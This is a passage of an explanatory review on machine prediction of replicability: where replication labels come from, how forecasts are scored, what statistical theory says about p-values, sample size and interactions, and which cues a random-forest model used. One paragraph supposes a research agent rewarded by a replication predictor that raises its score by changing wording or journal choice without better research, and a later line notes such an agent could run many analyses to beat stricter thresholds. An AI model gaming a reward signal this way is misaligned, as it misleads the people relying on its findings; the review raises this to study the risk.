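# Which surface cues drive machine predictions of replicability

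## How replication predictors are trained and scored

A replication is a study that repeats an earlier one on new data, with methods as close as possible to the original. Since about 2011, researchers in psychology, economics and related fields have run several hundred replications in large coordinated projects, and only about half found the original result again. Replications are slow and expensive, so researchers have tried to predict their outcomes. A replication predictor is a statistical model or a language model that takes a paper's text, or facts coded from it, and estimates the probability that a replication would succeed.

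*Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) distinguishes three ways to forecast whether a finding will replicate. People can forecast through surveys or prediction markets, where participants trade contracts that pay out if the finding replicates. An algorithm can use reported statistics and metadata, such as sample size, or a model can use the wording of the paper. In *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues (2019) proposed their model as a cheap way to direct resources to the replications that would be most informative.

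Replicability differs from reproducibility, which means getting the same answer from the same analysis of the same data. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) distinguishes the terms this way, but older papers often use "reproducibility" for both.

### Where the labels come from

To train a predictor, researchers need papers with known replication outcomes. These outcomes are the labels, and for most of the field's history only a few hundred existed.

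The first large batch of replication results came from the Reproducibility Project: Psychology. *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reported 100 replications by 270 contributors, all of studies from the 2008 issues of three psychology journals. Smaller projects followed in experimental economics and on social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. In the Many Labs projects, by contrast, many laboratories repeated the same experiments and pooled their data. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) compares several of these projects. They differ in ways that matter when training a model on their pooled results, including in statistical power, the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists.

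The largest source is SCORE, a programme that ran from 2019 to 2026 with money from DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. It collected replications together with human and machine forecasts of them. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) reported its replication results in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*.

| Project | Original findings | Successes | Power of the replications |
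|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility Project: Psychology | 97 positive findings, three journals, 2008 | 35 (36%) | about 92% for the original effect size |
| Experimental economics | 18 findings, two journals, 2011–2014 | 11 (61%) | about 90% for the original effect size |
| Many Labs 2 | 28 findings, several psychology outlets | 14 (50%) | substantially higher, from many sites |
| *Nature* and *Science* | 21 findings, 2010–2015 | 13 (62%) | 90% for half the original effect size |
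| SCORE | 164 papers, 54 journals, 2009–2018 | 80.8 (49%) | median 99.6% for the original effect size |

(SCORE's fraction arises because a paper with several claims counts as partly successful when only some of them replicate.)

For years, few replication outcomes were available for training. Nosek and Errington (2020), in *What is replication?*, counted 190 claims across six projects, of which 90 had replicated. Altmejd and colleagues started with 144 effects and dropped those with missing values, leaving 131 (56 successes and 75 failures). According to *PREreview of Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, by Chocolate Lobster (a pseudonym), Huang and colleagues (2026), the artificial traders in the reviewed paper had 402 outcomes to train on, even with SCORE outcomes added. New outcomes keep arriving. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge*,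 a public competition that began in 2025, scored teams on 132, 130 and 41 claims in its three rounds, and FORRT's *Making Replications Count* draws on an open database of replication attempts.

Labels are scarce because each one requires a research team to repeat a study. SCORE sampled 3,900 papers and made 1,500 of them eligible for replication. Teams started on 198 and finished 164. Those 164 were not selected purely at random, because a study had to be feasible and a team with the right skills had to be willing to repeat it. Psychology made up 24% of the sampled papers and 35% of those with finished replications, while political science fell from 14% to 9%. In the psychology project, too, the articles that no team claimed often required macaques, people with autism, eye trackers or brain scanners. Predictors are therefore trained mostly on studies that some team had the means to repeat,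 and almost only on positive results, because these are what the projects set out to replicate.

### What counts as success

Researchers usually call a replication successful if its result is statistically significant and in the same direction as the original. "Significant" normally means a p-value below 0.05, where the p-value is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no effect. Held, Pawel and Micheloud (2024), in *The assessment of replicability using the sum of p-values*, call this rule perhaps the most common criterion, and add that there is no agreed quantitative definition of replication success.

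Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen criteria for success to the SCORE replications. The success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%, with a median of 49.3%. It was lowest when success meant that the original estimate fell inside the replication's 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effect sizes compatible with the new data. It was highest when success meant that the combined effect was significant after pooling both studies, which is a lenient test when every original result was positive. The usual rule gave 49.3% when each paper counted once and 55.1% when each claim counted once.

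Two reasonable rules for judging replication can give opposite results for the same study. For example, a pair of studies with the typical values in SCORE would have an original correlation of 0.25, a replication correlation of 0.10, and 556 participants in the replication. The replication's confidence interval would run from about 0.02 to 0.18. The replication would succeed under the usual rule because the interval excludes zero, but fail under the confidence-interval rule because it also excludes 0.25. Across SCORE, the median correlation between pairs of criteria was only 0.51. In the earlier psychology project, the success rate was 36%, 39%, 47% or 68%, depending on the rule.

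Most predictors are trained on the usual criterion for replication, a significant result in the same direction as the original, so their forecasts may not carry over to other criteria. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, human forecasts of significance were associated with nearly every other indicator of success, but not with whether the replication's estimate fell within the range expected from the original.

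The labels are also noisy. In *Evaluation of replication success*, van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026) calculated how the criteria perform at sample sizes like SCORE's. When both studies measured the same true correlation of 0.1, the usual rule performed well only if the replication had at least 2,231 participants, but the median replication had 556. They conclude that one original study and one replication often provide too little information to determine whether a finding replicated. Tyner and colleagues point out that even when a label is correct, the two studies can share a confound or a faulty measure, so their results can agree while the interpretation is wrong in both.

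### From paper to probability

Predictors differ mainly in their inputs. Some take coded features, which are cues that researchers enter as numbers or categories, such as sample size or the type of effect. Others take running text. Three techniques are common.

A random forest consists of many decision trees. One tree might first split studies by whether the sample size exceeds a cutoff, then by whether the finding is a main effect of one variable or an interaction, where the effect of one variable depends on the value of another. Every path through the tree ends in a prediction. The forest grows each tree on a random subset of the features and averages their predictions.

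LASSO is a regression that forecasts from a weighted sum of the features and penalizes large weights. The penalty sets the weights of features that contribute little to exactly zero, which leaves a short, readable list of features. When two features carry nearly the same information, LASSO often keeps one and drops the other, so a feature missing from the list may still be closely related to replication.

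A text embedding converts a word or passage into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar ways. Another model then learns which numbers are associated with successful replication. The numbers aren't labeled with features such as "sample size", so finding out which cue the model has picked up requires separate analysis.

With so few labels, any of these models can fit chance patterns in its training data. To guard against this, Altmejd and colleagues used cross-validation. They trained on four fifths of their data, tested on the remaining fifth, and repeated this with new divisions until they had 100 results. Each test set held about 26 of the 131 studies, so a single study could change the accuracy on that test by almost four percentage points. They also registered predictions for the *Nature* and *Science* replications in advance, which is a harder test.

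### Scoring the forecasts

Suppose a model scores four claims. It gives 0.9 and 0.4 to the two that later replicate, and 0.7 and 0.2 to the two that fail.

Accuracy is the share of claims whose predictions fall on the correct side of a cutoff, usually 0.5. Here the predictions of 0.9 and 0.2 are right and the other two are wrong, so the model's accuracy is 50%. A useless model can score higher than that. In the data of Altmejd and colleagues, a rule that always predicts failure would be right 57% of the time.

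AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen replicable study above a randomly chosen non-replicable one. Chance is 0.5. In the example, the replicable claim at 0.9 scores above both non-replicable claims, and the one at 0.4 scores above only the non-replicable claim at 0.2. The model therefore ranks three of the four pairs correctly, which gives an AUC of 0.75.

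The Brier score is the mean squared gap between forecast and outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. This model's gaps are 0.1, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2, which give a score of 0.225. Lower scores are better, and this one is only slightly better than the 0.25 a model would get by always answering 0.5.

Halving all four scores leaves their order and the AUC unchanged but worsens the Brier score to about 0.27. This is because the Brier score, unlike the AUC, depends on calibration, the agreement between forecast probabilities and observed rates. Measuring calibration takes more than four claims. The Center for Open Science checks it by sorting claims into bins by predicted probability. Of the claims that a model places between 0.6 and 0.7, about 65% should replicate. If that bin holds 20 claims and only 9 replicate, the observed rate is 45% and the model is overconfident there by 20 points.

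Pawel and Held (2020), in *Probabilistic forecasting of replication studies*, computed the chance of a significant replication from only the original result and the two sample sizes. On 73 psychology studies, their best-scoring model ranked the studies fairly well, with an AUC of about 0.7. But it expected about 46 significant replications where only 24 occurred, and its Brier score of 0.289 was worse than the 0.25 that comes from predicting a 50% chance for every study.

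The benchmark of 0.25 is easy to beat when the replication rate is far from half. In those 73 studies, a forecaster who knew only the overall rate and answered 0.33 for every claim would have scored about 0.22. Pawel and Held therefore also report how much a model improves on that rate-only forecast, which is the fairer comparison.

### Why a perfect forecaster would still err

A replication is a statistical test, so its result depends partly on chance. Altmejd and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial set of studies in which every effect is real and every replication has 90% power. The best possible forecast is 0.9 for each study, which would be wrong about one time in ten and have a Brier score of 0.09 rather than 0. They argue for judging models against this maximum accuracy of 90%. An accuracy of 70% is 40% of the way from chance (50%) to 100%, but half of the way from chance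 to 90%.

The practical ceiling on accuracy is probably lower for many claims, because projects usually state power for the effect size in the original paper, and original estimates tend to be too large. SCORE's median power of 99.6% is calculated from the published effects. If the true correlation is 0.10, the median that its replications found, a replication with 556 participants comes out significant in the right direction only about 65% of the time. Someone who knew the true effect would still predict the wrong result for about a third of such claims. Claims with no true effect are easier to predict, because their replications succeed by luck only 2.5% of the time. The ceiling for a whole set of studies depends on the unknown mix of true effects in it.

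### Why a cue can predict replication

A surface cue is a property of a paper or its record that a reader can observe without checking the data or repeating the study. A cue can correlate with replicability because it affects replicability, because both have a common cause, or because it indicates which group a study belongs to.

Sample size is the clearest example of a cue that directly affects whether a result replicates. If a team recruits twice as many participants, its estimate becomes more precise and a significant result is less likely to be a fluke. A very small p-value predicts successful replication mostly because a large true effect tends to produce both. An author who tries one analysis after another until the p-value shrinks gets a small p-value without a large true effect.

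A model could also use a study's subfield to predict whether it will replicate, inferring the subfield from the journal's name or from typical vocabulary. In the Reproducibility Project: Psychology, 21 of 42 findings in cognitive psychology replicated, compared with 14 of 55 in social psychology. If a social psychologist published the same study in a cognitive journal, the journal cue would change even though the study was identical.

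Many cues are related to replicability in more than one of these ways. Altmejd and colleagues found that 44% of the social psychology experiments in their data tested interactions, compared with 27% of the cognitive ones, so testing an interaction is partly a sign of the subfield. But a test of an interaction also has less statistical power at a given sample size, which is a separate reason for it to replicate less often.

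None of this matters much for forecasting alone, as long as new papers resemble the old ones, but it does matter once somebody gains from a high score. Suppose the developers of a research agent, an AI system that chooses, runs, analyses and writes up studies with little human direction, reward it with the output of a replication predictor. This would appeal to them because a trained model can score a paper almost at once, whereas Tyner and 291 co-authors had to run new studies to obtain outcomes for 164 papers. The agent could raise its score by running larger studies, which would also make its findings replicate more often. It could also raise its score by changing its wording or its choice of journal. We therefore need to establish, for each cue, how much such an agent could raise its score without improving its research.

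## What statistical theory says p-values, sample size and interactions should reveal

A finding should be more likely to replicate if its p-value is very small, if its sample is large, and if it is a main effect rather than an interaction. Elementary statistics is enough to derive and quantify these expectations. It also explains how the cues can mislead, since researchers can get an impressive number from strong evidence or by searching through many analyses.

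### The chance of a second significant result

In *Exact replication*, Piper, Grittner and colleagues (2019) start with their own experiment on 20 mice that had suffered strokes. The ten mice that received the drug valproic acid had 37% less brain damage on average than the ten that did not (p = 0.047). The team planned to repeat the experiment at the same size, but calculated that the repeat would have only a 52% chance of reaching significance even if the true effect was as large as the observed one. Because those are nearly the odds of a coin flip, they flipped a coin on video instead of repeating the experiment, and got heads.

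A simple version of this calculation needs only the original p-value. The first step is to convert it to a z-score, which is the number of standard errors between the estimate and zero. (The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate.) A two-sided p-value of 0.05 corresponds to a z-score of 1.96, a p-value of 0.04 to 2.05, and a p-value of 0.001 to 3.29. Now suppose that the true effect equals the estimate. The z-score of a same-sized replication will then vary around the original z-score with a standard deviation of 1, and the replication succeeds if its z-score is above 1.96. The chance of success is

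Φ(z − 1.96),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. For an original p-value of 0.04 this is Φ(0.09), or about 54%. For 0.001 it is Φ(1.33), or 91%. For exactly 0.05 it is one half, because a replication centred on the threshold lands above it as often as below.

*Power Calculations for Replication Studies* (Micheloud and Held, 2020) calls this quantity conditional power and extends it to replications of other sizes. If the replication has c times as many participants as the original, its expected z-score is √c times as large. For an original p-value of 0.04, doubling the sample raises conditional power from 54% to 83%. Piper and colleagues point out that without a larger sample, the original p-value would have to be 0.00032 for conditional power to reach 95%.

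### Allowing for uncertainty in the original estimate

The original estimate contains chance error too, and conditional power ignores it. Suppose that, before the study, every effect size was equally plausible (statisticians call this a flat prior). After the study, the plausible values of the true effect form a bell curve around the estimate, with a standard deviation of one standard error. The replication adds its own chance error of the same size. Variances add, so the replication's z-score now varies around the original with a standard deviation of √2, and the chance of success becomes

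Φ((z − 1.96) / √2).

This gives 53% for an original p-value of 0.04 and 83% for 0.001. Micheloud and Held call this version predictive power and note that it is always closer to 50% than conditional power is. The two are equal at a p-value of 0.05 and diverge as it falls, as *A New Standard for the Analysis and Design of Replication Studies* (2018) also reports. Even with an infinitely large replication, predictive power cannot exceed 1 − p/2, or 98% for a p-value of 0.04, because the original estimate may point in the wrong direction.

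A flat prior is still too generous, since it treats enormous effects as no less plausible than small ones. A better approach is to estimate from published results how large true effects usually are. van Zwet and Goodman (2022), in *How large should the next study be?*, did this with 45,955 results from the Cochrane database, a collection of medical evidence, mostly from randomized trials. Each observed z-score is a true value plus chance error with a known spread, so they fitted a curve to the observed scores and removed the error mathematically. They found that the median study had only 15% power to detect its true effect. Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, made similar estimates for the studies in three large replication projects, after correcting for journals' preference for significant results.

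The table compares the resulting chances that a replication of the same size succeeds. The medical figures come from van Zwet and Goodman, and the figures in the last three columns come from Vu and Faridani.

| Original p-value | True effect equals estimate | Flat prior | Medical trials | Experimental economics | Psychology | *Nature* and *Science* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50% | 50% | 29% | 25% | 22% | 10% |
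| 0.01 | 73% | 67% | 44% | 40% | 37% | 23% |
| 0.005 | 80% | 73% | 50% | 46% | 44% | 33% |
| 0.001 | 91% | 83% | 64% | – | – | – |

A finding in experimental economics needs a p-value below 0.00006 to have an 80% chance of replicating, and only 3 of the 18 findings in that project had a p-value that low.

Not all estimates are this low. In *Heterogeneity in the Replicability of Psychological and Social Sciences*, Ulrich Schimmack used a different statistical model to analyse 222 significant results from the Reproducibility Project: Psychology and SCORE. He estimated that barely significant findings had a 54% chance of replicating and that the average was 68%. But only about 43% of the 222 had replicated, although the replications often had larger samples than the originals. Schimmack suspects that the true effects were smaller in the replications, for instance because the participants came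 from another population. This may explain part of the gap, since among studies with z-scores above 6, 21 of the 24 close replications succeeded, compared with 6 of the 12 that departed further from the original. Predictions based only on p-values can't account for how closely a replication will follow the original study.

### Why significant results overstate effects

If many teams run the same study of an effect that lies exactly 1.96 standard errors from zero, each study has 50% power. Half of the teams get a significant result, and all of them overestimate the effect, because an estimate has to exceed the true value to be significant. Their typical z-score is 2.63. Putting that number into the first formula gives a 75% chance of replication, when the true chance is 50%. The error is larger for studies with less power. Schimmack shows in *Predicting Replication Outcomes* that studies with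 20% power appear to have 67% when the nonsignificant ones are left out.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse. It lowers the true chance of replication below what either formula gives, because both use the published estimate without correcting for the selection. It also affects replicators who plan for 90% power against the published effect. *Can the Replication Rate Tell Us About Publication Bias?* (2022) proves that their replications will succeed less than 90% of the time on average, even if journals publish everything, because a replication rate counts only findings that were significant the first time.

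Vu and Faridani prove that publication bias has no effect on the low figures in the table. Suppose a journal accepts every study with a p-value of 0.04 and one in ten with a p-value of 0.20. Studies with a p-value of 0.04 will be overrepresented in the journal, but they are still a fair sample of all studies with that p-value, so their chance of replicating is the same as it would be without the bias. That chance is low because small true effects are common and most studies are too small to detect them reliably. The proof assumes that each estimate differs from the true effect only through random error, so it doesn't cover researchers who try several analyses and report the best one.

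### Whether the replication chance measures evidence

Steven Goodman calculated the 50% figure for a p-value of 0.05 in 1992 and argued that p-values overstate the evidence against the hypothesis of no effect. Senn (2002), in *A comment on replication, p-values and evidence*, agreed with the calculation but didn't think it supported that argument. Researchers want to know whether a treatment works, which is different from the chance that one more trial will be significant, since that chance depends on the size of the trial. If half of a long series of trials were significant, that would be convincing evidence that the treatment worked. Senn considered the modest figure desirable because, if a p-value of 0.05 almost guaranteed another one at least as small, a study that nobody had run yet would provide nearly as much evidence as a finished one. The philosopher Deborah Mayo reprinted parts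 of Senn's letter in *Modest replication probabilities of p-values* (2025) because she thinks that newer attempts to reinterpret p-values in terms of replication probabilities distort the purpose of significance tests.

The medical data support Senn's distinction. Van Zwet and Steven Goodman estimate that a trial with a p-value of 0.05 gets the direction of the effect right 93% of the time, but that a replication of the same size would be significant only 29% of the time. Most failed replications of such trials would therefore miss a real effect.

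The same p-value is a worse sign in some literatures than in others. Vu and Faridani call an effect "near null" if a study of the same size would have less than a 5% chance of detecting it. They estimate that, at a p-value of 0.05, 16% of findings in experimental economics are near null, compared with 76% in the *Nature* and *Science* project. A failed replication raises the economics figure only to 21%, while a successful one lowers it to 2%. The labels used to train a replication predictor therefore reveal much more about whether a finding is true when they record a success.

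Other critics doubt that a single p-value is much use even for forecasting. *The earth is flat (p > 0.05)* (2017) points out that two studies with identical estimates can fall on opposite sides of 0.05 just because their samples differ in size. Piper and colleagues cite Miller and Schwarz, who concluded that it is essentially impossible to predict whether a particular significant finding will replicate. Vu and Faridani's estimates give this view some support, because findings with the same p-value differ greatly in their chance of replicating. For the economics findings with a p-value of 0.05, the average chance is 25%, but 20% of them have less than a 5% chance.

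Across many studies, the p-value does better. Vu and Faridani used their curves to forecast 70 replications, adjusting for the replications' larger samples, and got a Brier score of 0.216. Prediction markets scored 0.220 on the same replications. Schimmack reports that a simple rule, which predicts success whenever the p-value is below 0.005, was right for 74 of 103 replications, while the markets were right for 75. So p-values predicted replication about as well as a crowd of experts who could read the whole paper. Still, 0.216 is only moderately better than the uninformed benchmark of 0.25.

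### Sample size and the share of true findings

Sample size also affects the share of significant results that are true. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 200 are true. With 80% power, they detect 160 of the true ones. With a 5% false positive rate, they also get 40 significant results from the 800 false hypotheses. So 160 of the 200 significant results, or 80%, are true.

Now suppose the samples are smaller and power is only 30%. The researchers detect 60 true effects. They still get 40 false positives, because the 5% rate does not depend on sample size. Only 60% of their significant results are true, even though they used the same threshold and did nothing improper.

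If replicators then repeat every significant finding with 90% power, they will confirm 90% of the true ones and, by chance, 2.5% of the false ones. In the first case, 144 true findings and 1 false one replicate out of 200, a rate of 72.5%. In the second, 54 true findings and 1 false one replicate out of 100, a rate of 55%.

The replication rate is lower if the replicators plan around the published effect instead. When the original study has 30% power, the average significant estimate is 1.8 times the true effect. A replication with 90% power to detect that inflated effect has only 43% power to detect the true effect, and the replication rate drops to 27%. The table gives the same calculation for three levels of original power.

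| Power of the original studies | True positives | False positives | Share true | Replication rate at 90% real power | Replication rate if planned from the average published effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 160 | 40 | 80% | 72.5% | 66% |
| 30% | 60 | 40 | 60% | 55% | 27% |
| 10% | 20 | 40 | 33% | 32% | 7% |

The gap between large and small studies depends on the assumed share of true hypotheses. If 500 of the 1,000 hypotheses were true, 94% of significant results would be true at 80% power and 86% at 30% power. Sample size therefore matters most in fields where researchers test hypotheses that are unlikely to be true.

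Published results follow the expected pattern. Vu and Faridani applied a second method to 21,740 test results from 684 articles in leading economics journals. They estimate that a randomized trial with a p-value of 0.05 has a 34% chance of replicating at the same size, compared with 25% for the mostly smaller laboratory experiments. For studies that draw causal conclusions from observational data, usually with very large samples, the chance is 43% to 50%. Across the seven groups of studies they compared, the chance rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the median sample size.

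Readers can learn a good deal about the strength of the evidence from sample size, but very little about the researcher's conduct, because samples are often small for reasons of cost or ethics. For example, a team that studies strokes in mice has good reason to use as few animals as it can.

### Why p-values just under 0.05 look suspicious

When an effect is real and studies have decent power, most of the significant p-values are far below 0.05. With 80% power, about 74% of significant results have a p-value below 0.01, and only 3% fall between 0.04 and 0.05. With 30% power, the shares are 42% and 11%. If there is no effect, all p-values are equally likely, so each of these two ranges, which are both 0.01 wide, contains 20% of the significant results.

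If each team runs one planned analysis, no mixture of real effects and pure noise should therefore produce more p-values between 0.04 and 0.05 than below 0.01. If a literature has an excess of p-values just under 0.05, researchers probably adjusted their analyses until p fell below 0.05.

The same reasoning applies to one paper with several experiments. Whatever its power, a study has at most a 24% chance of a p-value between 0.01 and 0.05. The chance that four independent experiments in a paper all give p-values in that range is therefore at most about 0.3%, unless the paper omits other experiments or analyses.

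A shortage of results just above 0.05 is more ambiguous, because it also arises if authors analyse their data honestly but don't publish their nonsignificant studies. In *Wilson and Wixted's False False-Positive Rates*, Schimmack examined the original versions of ten psychology findings that Many Labs 5, a later project, had replicated. All ten were significant, several with z-scores barely above 1.96. Chance doesn't produce a jump in the number of results between p-values of 0.06 and 0.04, so some selection must have taken place, but it could have happened during the analysis or afterwards.

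The effect of trying several analyses is easy to calculate. If there is no real effect, one analysis has a 95% chance of coming out nonsignificant. For k independent analyses the chance that all of them do is 0.95^k, so the chance of at least one significant result is

1 − 0.95^k.

If there is no real effect, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% threshold is 23% for five independent analyses, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty. Alternative analyses of a single dataset usually overlap, so their results are similar and the chance is lower, though it can still be high. Schimmack cites a 2011 demonstration by Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn that common but questionable practices can push the false-positive rate above 50%.

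A stricter threshold reduces false positives when a researcher runs a fixed number of analyses. At a threshold of 0.005, ten analyses of pure noise have a 5% chance of producing a significant result. A hundred analyses have a chance of 1 − 0.995^100, or 39%, nearly the same as ten analyses at 0.05. A researcher can therefore offset a tenfold stricter threshold by running ten times as many analyses. Vu and Faridani warn that stricter thresholds might intensify this searching, and a research agent that searches over analyses automatically can easily run the extra ones.

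After a search like this, the p-value no longer indicates how likely a result is to replicate. If an author finds a p-value of 0.004 on the hundredth analysis of noise, the first formula gives an 82% chance of replication, but the real chance is 2.5%. A reader who sees only the final paper cannot tell this p-value from one that came from a single planned analysis.

Milder manipulation does much less damage. Vu and Faridani consider an author who reports a p-value of 0.06 as 0.049. This is misconduct, but a result at 0.06 is almost as likely to replicate as one at 0.049, so believing the false number barely changes a forecast. They also compare research designs within economics. Earlier work found more signs of selective analysis in studies using instrumental variables (a way of drawing causal conclusions from observational data) than in randomized trials. Yet barely significant findings from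 the instrumental-variable studies have a higher estimated chance of replicating, because their samples are larger. A cluster of p-values just under 0.05 is therefore reasonable evidence about how authors behaved, but much weaker evidence about which of two literatures will replicate more often.

### Why interactions are fragile

Suppose an experimenter treats half of N people, and half of each group are women. The main effect is the difference between the treated and untreated averages, each of which comes from N/2 people. If individual outcomes have standard deviation σ, the standard error of this difference is 2σ/√N.

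The interaction is the treatment effect among women minus the treatment effect among men. It involves four averages, each from N/4 people, so its standard error is 4σ/√N, twice that of the main effect. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, an interaction as large as the main effect needs four times the sample for the same power. An interaction half as large as the main effect needs sixteen times the sample.

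The statistician Andrew Gelman made this argument in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018). He calculated that a study with 80% power for its main effect has 10% power for an interaction half that size. The interactions that do reach significance in such a study overestimate the true effect more than threefold on average.

How large interactions usually are is a matter of judgement, and Gelman treats one half as a starting point. His later post, *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), goes through the alternatives for a treatment with an average effect of 20:

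| Effect in group A | Effect in group B | Size of the interaction | Sample needed, relative to the main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 25 | 10 | 16 times |
| 10 | 30 | 20 | 4 times |
| 0 | 40 | 40 | the same |

The last row is less reassuring than it looks for psychologists, who often predict that an effect will vanish under some condition, because it compares the interaction with an average over both groups. Suppose a first experiment tested only group B and found the effect of 40. To show in a second experiment that the effect is absent in group A, the researchers must estimate an interaction of 40. At the same sample size, the standard error is twice as large as in the first experiment, so they need four times as many people for the same power. If they keep the old sample size and the first experiment had 80% power, the second has 29%.

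With power this low, many significant interactions will be false even if researchers do nothing wrong. If 200 of 1,000 tested hypotheses are true and power is 10%, only a third of the significant results are true, and at most 32% would replicate in studies with 90% power. This is enough to explain why interactions have replicated less often than main effects in the large projects.

Interactions also give authors more chances to find a significant result. A treatment has one main effect, but authors can test whether that effect differs by sex, age, income, marital status or any other characteristic they recorded. With ten unrelated characteristics and no real effects, the chance of at least one significant interaction is again 40%. Gelman calls interactions an "escape valve" for studies whose main effect did not appear. In one of his examples, a claim that the menstrual cycle influences women's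 political attitudes depended on splitting the women by whether they had a partner.

If researchers predicted the interaction in advance and recruited enough people to test it, neither problem applies. A predictor that receives only the label "interaction" will still rate that study as less likely to replicate, as it does other interaction studies.

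## Models trained on coded features of studies

A p-value alone predicts replication about as well as a crowd of experts. Altmejd and colleagues tested whether a model predicts replication better when it also uses facts such as the number of authors, the length of the paper and whether the researchers paid their participants. Later teams copied their design or reanalysed their data, so much of what is known about coded features goes back to this one model.

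### Data and training

The data came from the Reproducibility Project: Psychology, the experimental economics project and two Many Labs projects. For each of the 131 pairs of original and replication, the team coded three groups of features:

- **Statistics of the original study:** sample size, effect size, p-value, and whether the finding was a main effect or an interaction.
- **The paper and its authors:** citations, number of authors and their past success, page count, and how participants were compensated.
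- **Facts about the replication that were known before it ran:** for example, the seniority and gender composition of the replication team, and whether both studies used the same country, language and type of participant.

They gave no theoretical reason for including any particular feature and gathered as many as they could. They describe the result as a proof of concept, with an "indiscriminately selected feature set" and a dataset that is arguably too small.

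A random forest has settings that researchers must choose, such as how many features each split may consider. If they try several settings on the test data and report the best score, that score is too high because it is partly luck. Altmejd and colleagues therefore nested a second cross-validation inside the one described earlier. They divided each training set into ten parts and used those to find the settings with the highest AUC. Then they retrained the model on the whole training set and scored it on the held-out fifth of the studies.

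This removed most but not all of the problem. The team also compared several algorithms on the held-out studies and kept the random forest because it scored best. They acknowledge that this may make their results somewhat optimistic, so they also report the registered forecasts.

### Accuracy

The abstract gives an AUC of 0.77, and the results section gives a median of 0.79. Accuracy was about 70%, compared with 57% for always predicting failure to replicate. A linear model with the same features had an AUC of 0.72.

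The forest correctly classified 80% of the failed replications (roughly 60 of 75) but only 56% of the successful ones (roughly 31 of 56). Elsewhere, the paper reports rates of 75% and about 70% for the same model, taken from a curve, which is a smaller gap. If users lower the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.3, the model misses fewer than 10% of the successes but labels almost 70% of the failures as successes.

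A second random forest predicted the size of the replication effect relative to the original effect. It did much worse, explaining 19% of the variation in cross-validation and 7% in the later registered test.

That test covered the 21 experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. The model predicted 15 of the outcomes correctly (71%), with an AUC of 0.73. Always predicting success would have been right 62% of the time, because 13 of the 21 findings replicated. With so few studies, the 95% confidence interval for the model's accuracy runs from about 48% to 89%, which includes that baseline.

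Prediction markets did better than the model on these 21 studies. On average, the model's probabilities were 0.43 away from the outcome, compared with 0.30 for the market and 0.35 for a survey of researchers. Answering 50% every time would have given 0.50. On 55 of the earlier studies, the model was right slightly more often than the market, which was right 65.5% of the time. But the model had been developed on data that included those 55 studies, so the registered test is the fairer comparison.

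When the model and the market disagreed about a *Nature* or *Science* study, the model had often wrongly predicted failure. One likely reason is that these replications had more power than most in its training data. Altmejd and colleagues note that their model does not capture well how a larger replication sample raises the chance of success, because replication power hardly varied in the training data.

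### Which cues the forest used

The team measured a feature's importance by how often the forest's trees split on it. By this measure, the three most important features were the original study's post-hoc power, p-value and effect size.

These three features carry much of the same information. Post-hoc power, as Vu and Faridani define it, equals conditional power for a replication of equal size, so for a simple test it can be calculated directly from the p-value. A decision tree splits studies at a cutoff, so only their order on a feature matters. Splitting at a p-value of 0.005 produces the same two groups as splitting at a post-hoc power of 80%.

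Effect size gives the random forest information that the p-value does not. Altmejd and colleagues describe the two as transformations of the same quantity, but this is exact only for studies with equal sample sizes. For example, a correlation of 0.5 among 20 people and a correlation of 0.2 among 125 people both have a p-value of about 0.025.

The top ten features also included whether the effect was an interaction, and citations ranked high. The number of authors, the length of the paper and the lack of performance incentives for participants added to the model's accuracy.

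Importance scores of this kind are easy to misread, for three reasons.

First, importance scores don't show whether a feature raises or lowers the forecast. A feature's score goes up whenever a tree splits on it, whichever side of the split gets the higher forecast. One tree can give highly cited papers a higher forecast, another can give them a lower one among studies with small samples, and both splits add to the importance of citations. A high rank for citations therefore doesn't show whether well-cited papers replicate more or less often.

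To see whether each feature was associated with a higher or lower chance of replication, Altmejd and colleagues selected features with LASSO and refitted them in an ordinary regression. Interaction effects, more authors, longer papers and a lack of performance incentives were all associated with a lower chance. But these are average linear relationships, and they warn that the random forest may use the same feature in the opposite direction for almost all studies.

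Second, correlated features split importance among themselves more or less arbitrarily. Suppose a forest uses the p-value for 30% of its splits. If somebody adds post-hoc power to the data, each tree uses whichever of the two is available at a given split, and each feature might account for about 15% of splits. A third feature with 20% would then rank first, although the forest relies on the strength of the evidence as much as before. In the actual ranking, the three statistical features came first even though they split importance in this way, so the forest probably depends on them more than their individual scores suggest.

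Third, ranking features by how often trees split on them favours features with many possible cutoffs. A tree can split papers at dozens of citation counts, but in only one way by interaction status. The high rank of interaction status is therefore stronger evidence of its importance than the high rank of citation count is.

Rankings can also change with the choice of model. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025), a study of cooperation games, compared feature importance across five models trained on the same data. Whether players could communicate ranked first in all five. The order of the other features varied, though the directions of their effects were mostly consistent. According to the paper, feature importance may have little practical value when the model predicts poorly. By analogy, the top of the ranking for replication deserves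 more trust than the order further down.

Some of the lower-ranked cues may be proxies for a study's journal or field. The main social psychology journal in the dataset publishes long articles, so paper length may partly indicate the journal. Experimental economists nearly always pay participants according to their decisions, while psychologists often give course credit. A lack of performance incentives may therefore partly indicate that a study is from psychology, where fewer findings replicated. Differences between original and replication in language, location or type of participant had no robust association with the outcome.

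### What happened when the team removed features

Removing features and retraining the model is a more direct test than counting splits. Altmejd and colleagues reported three such tests.

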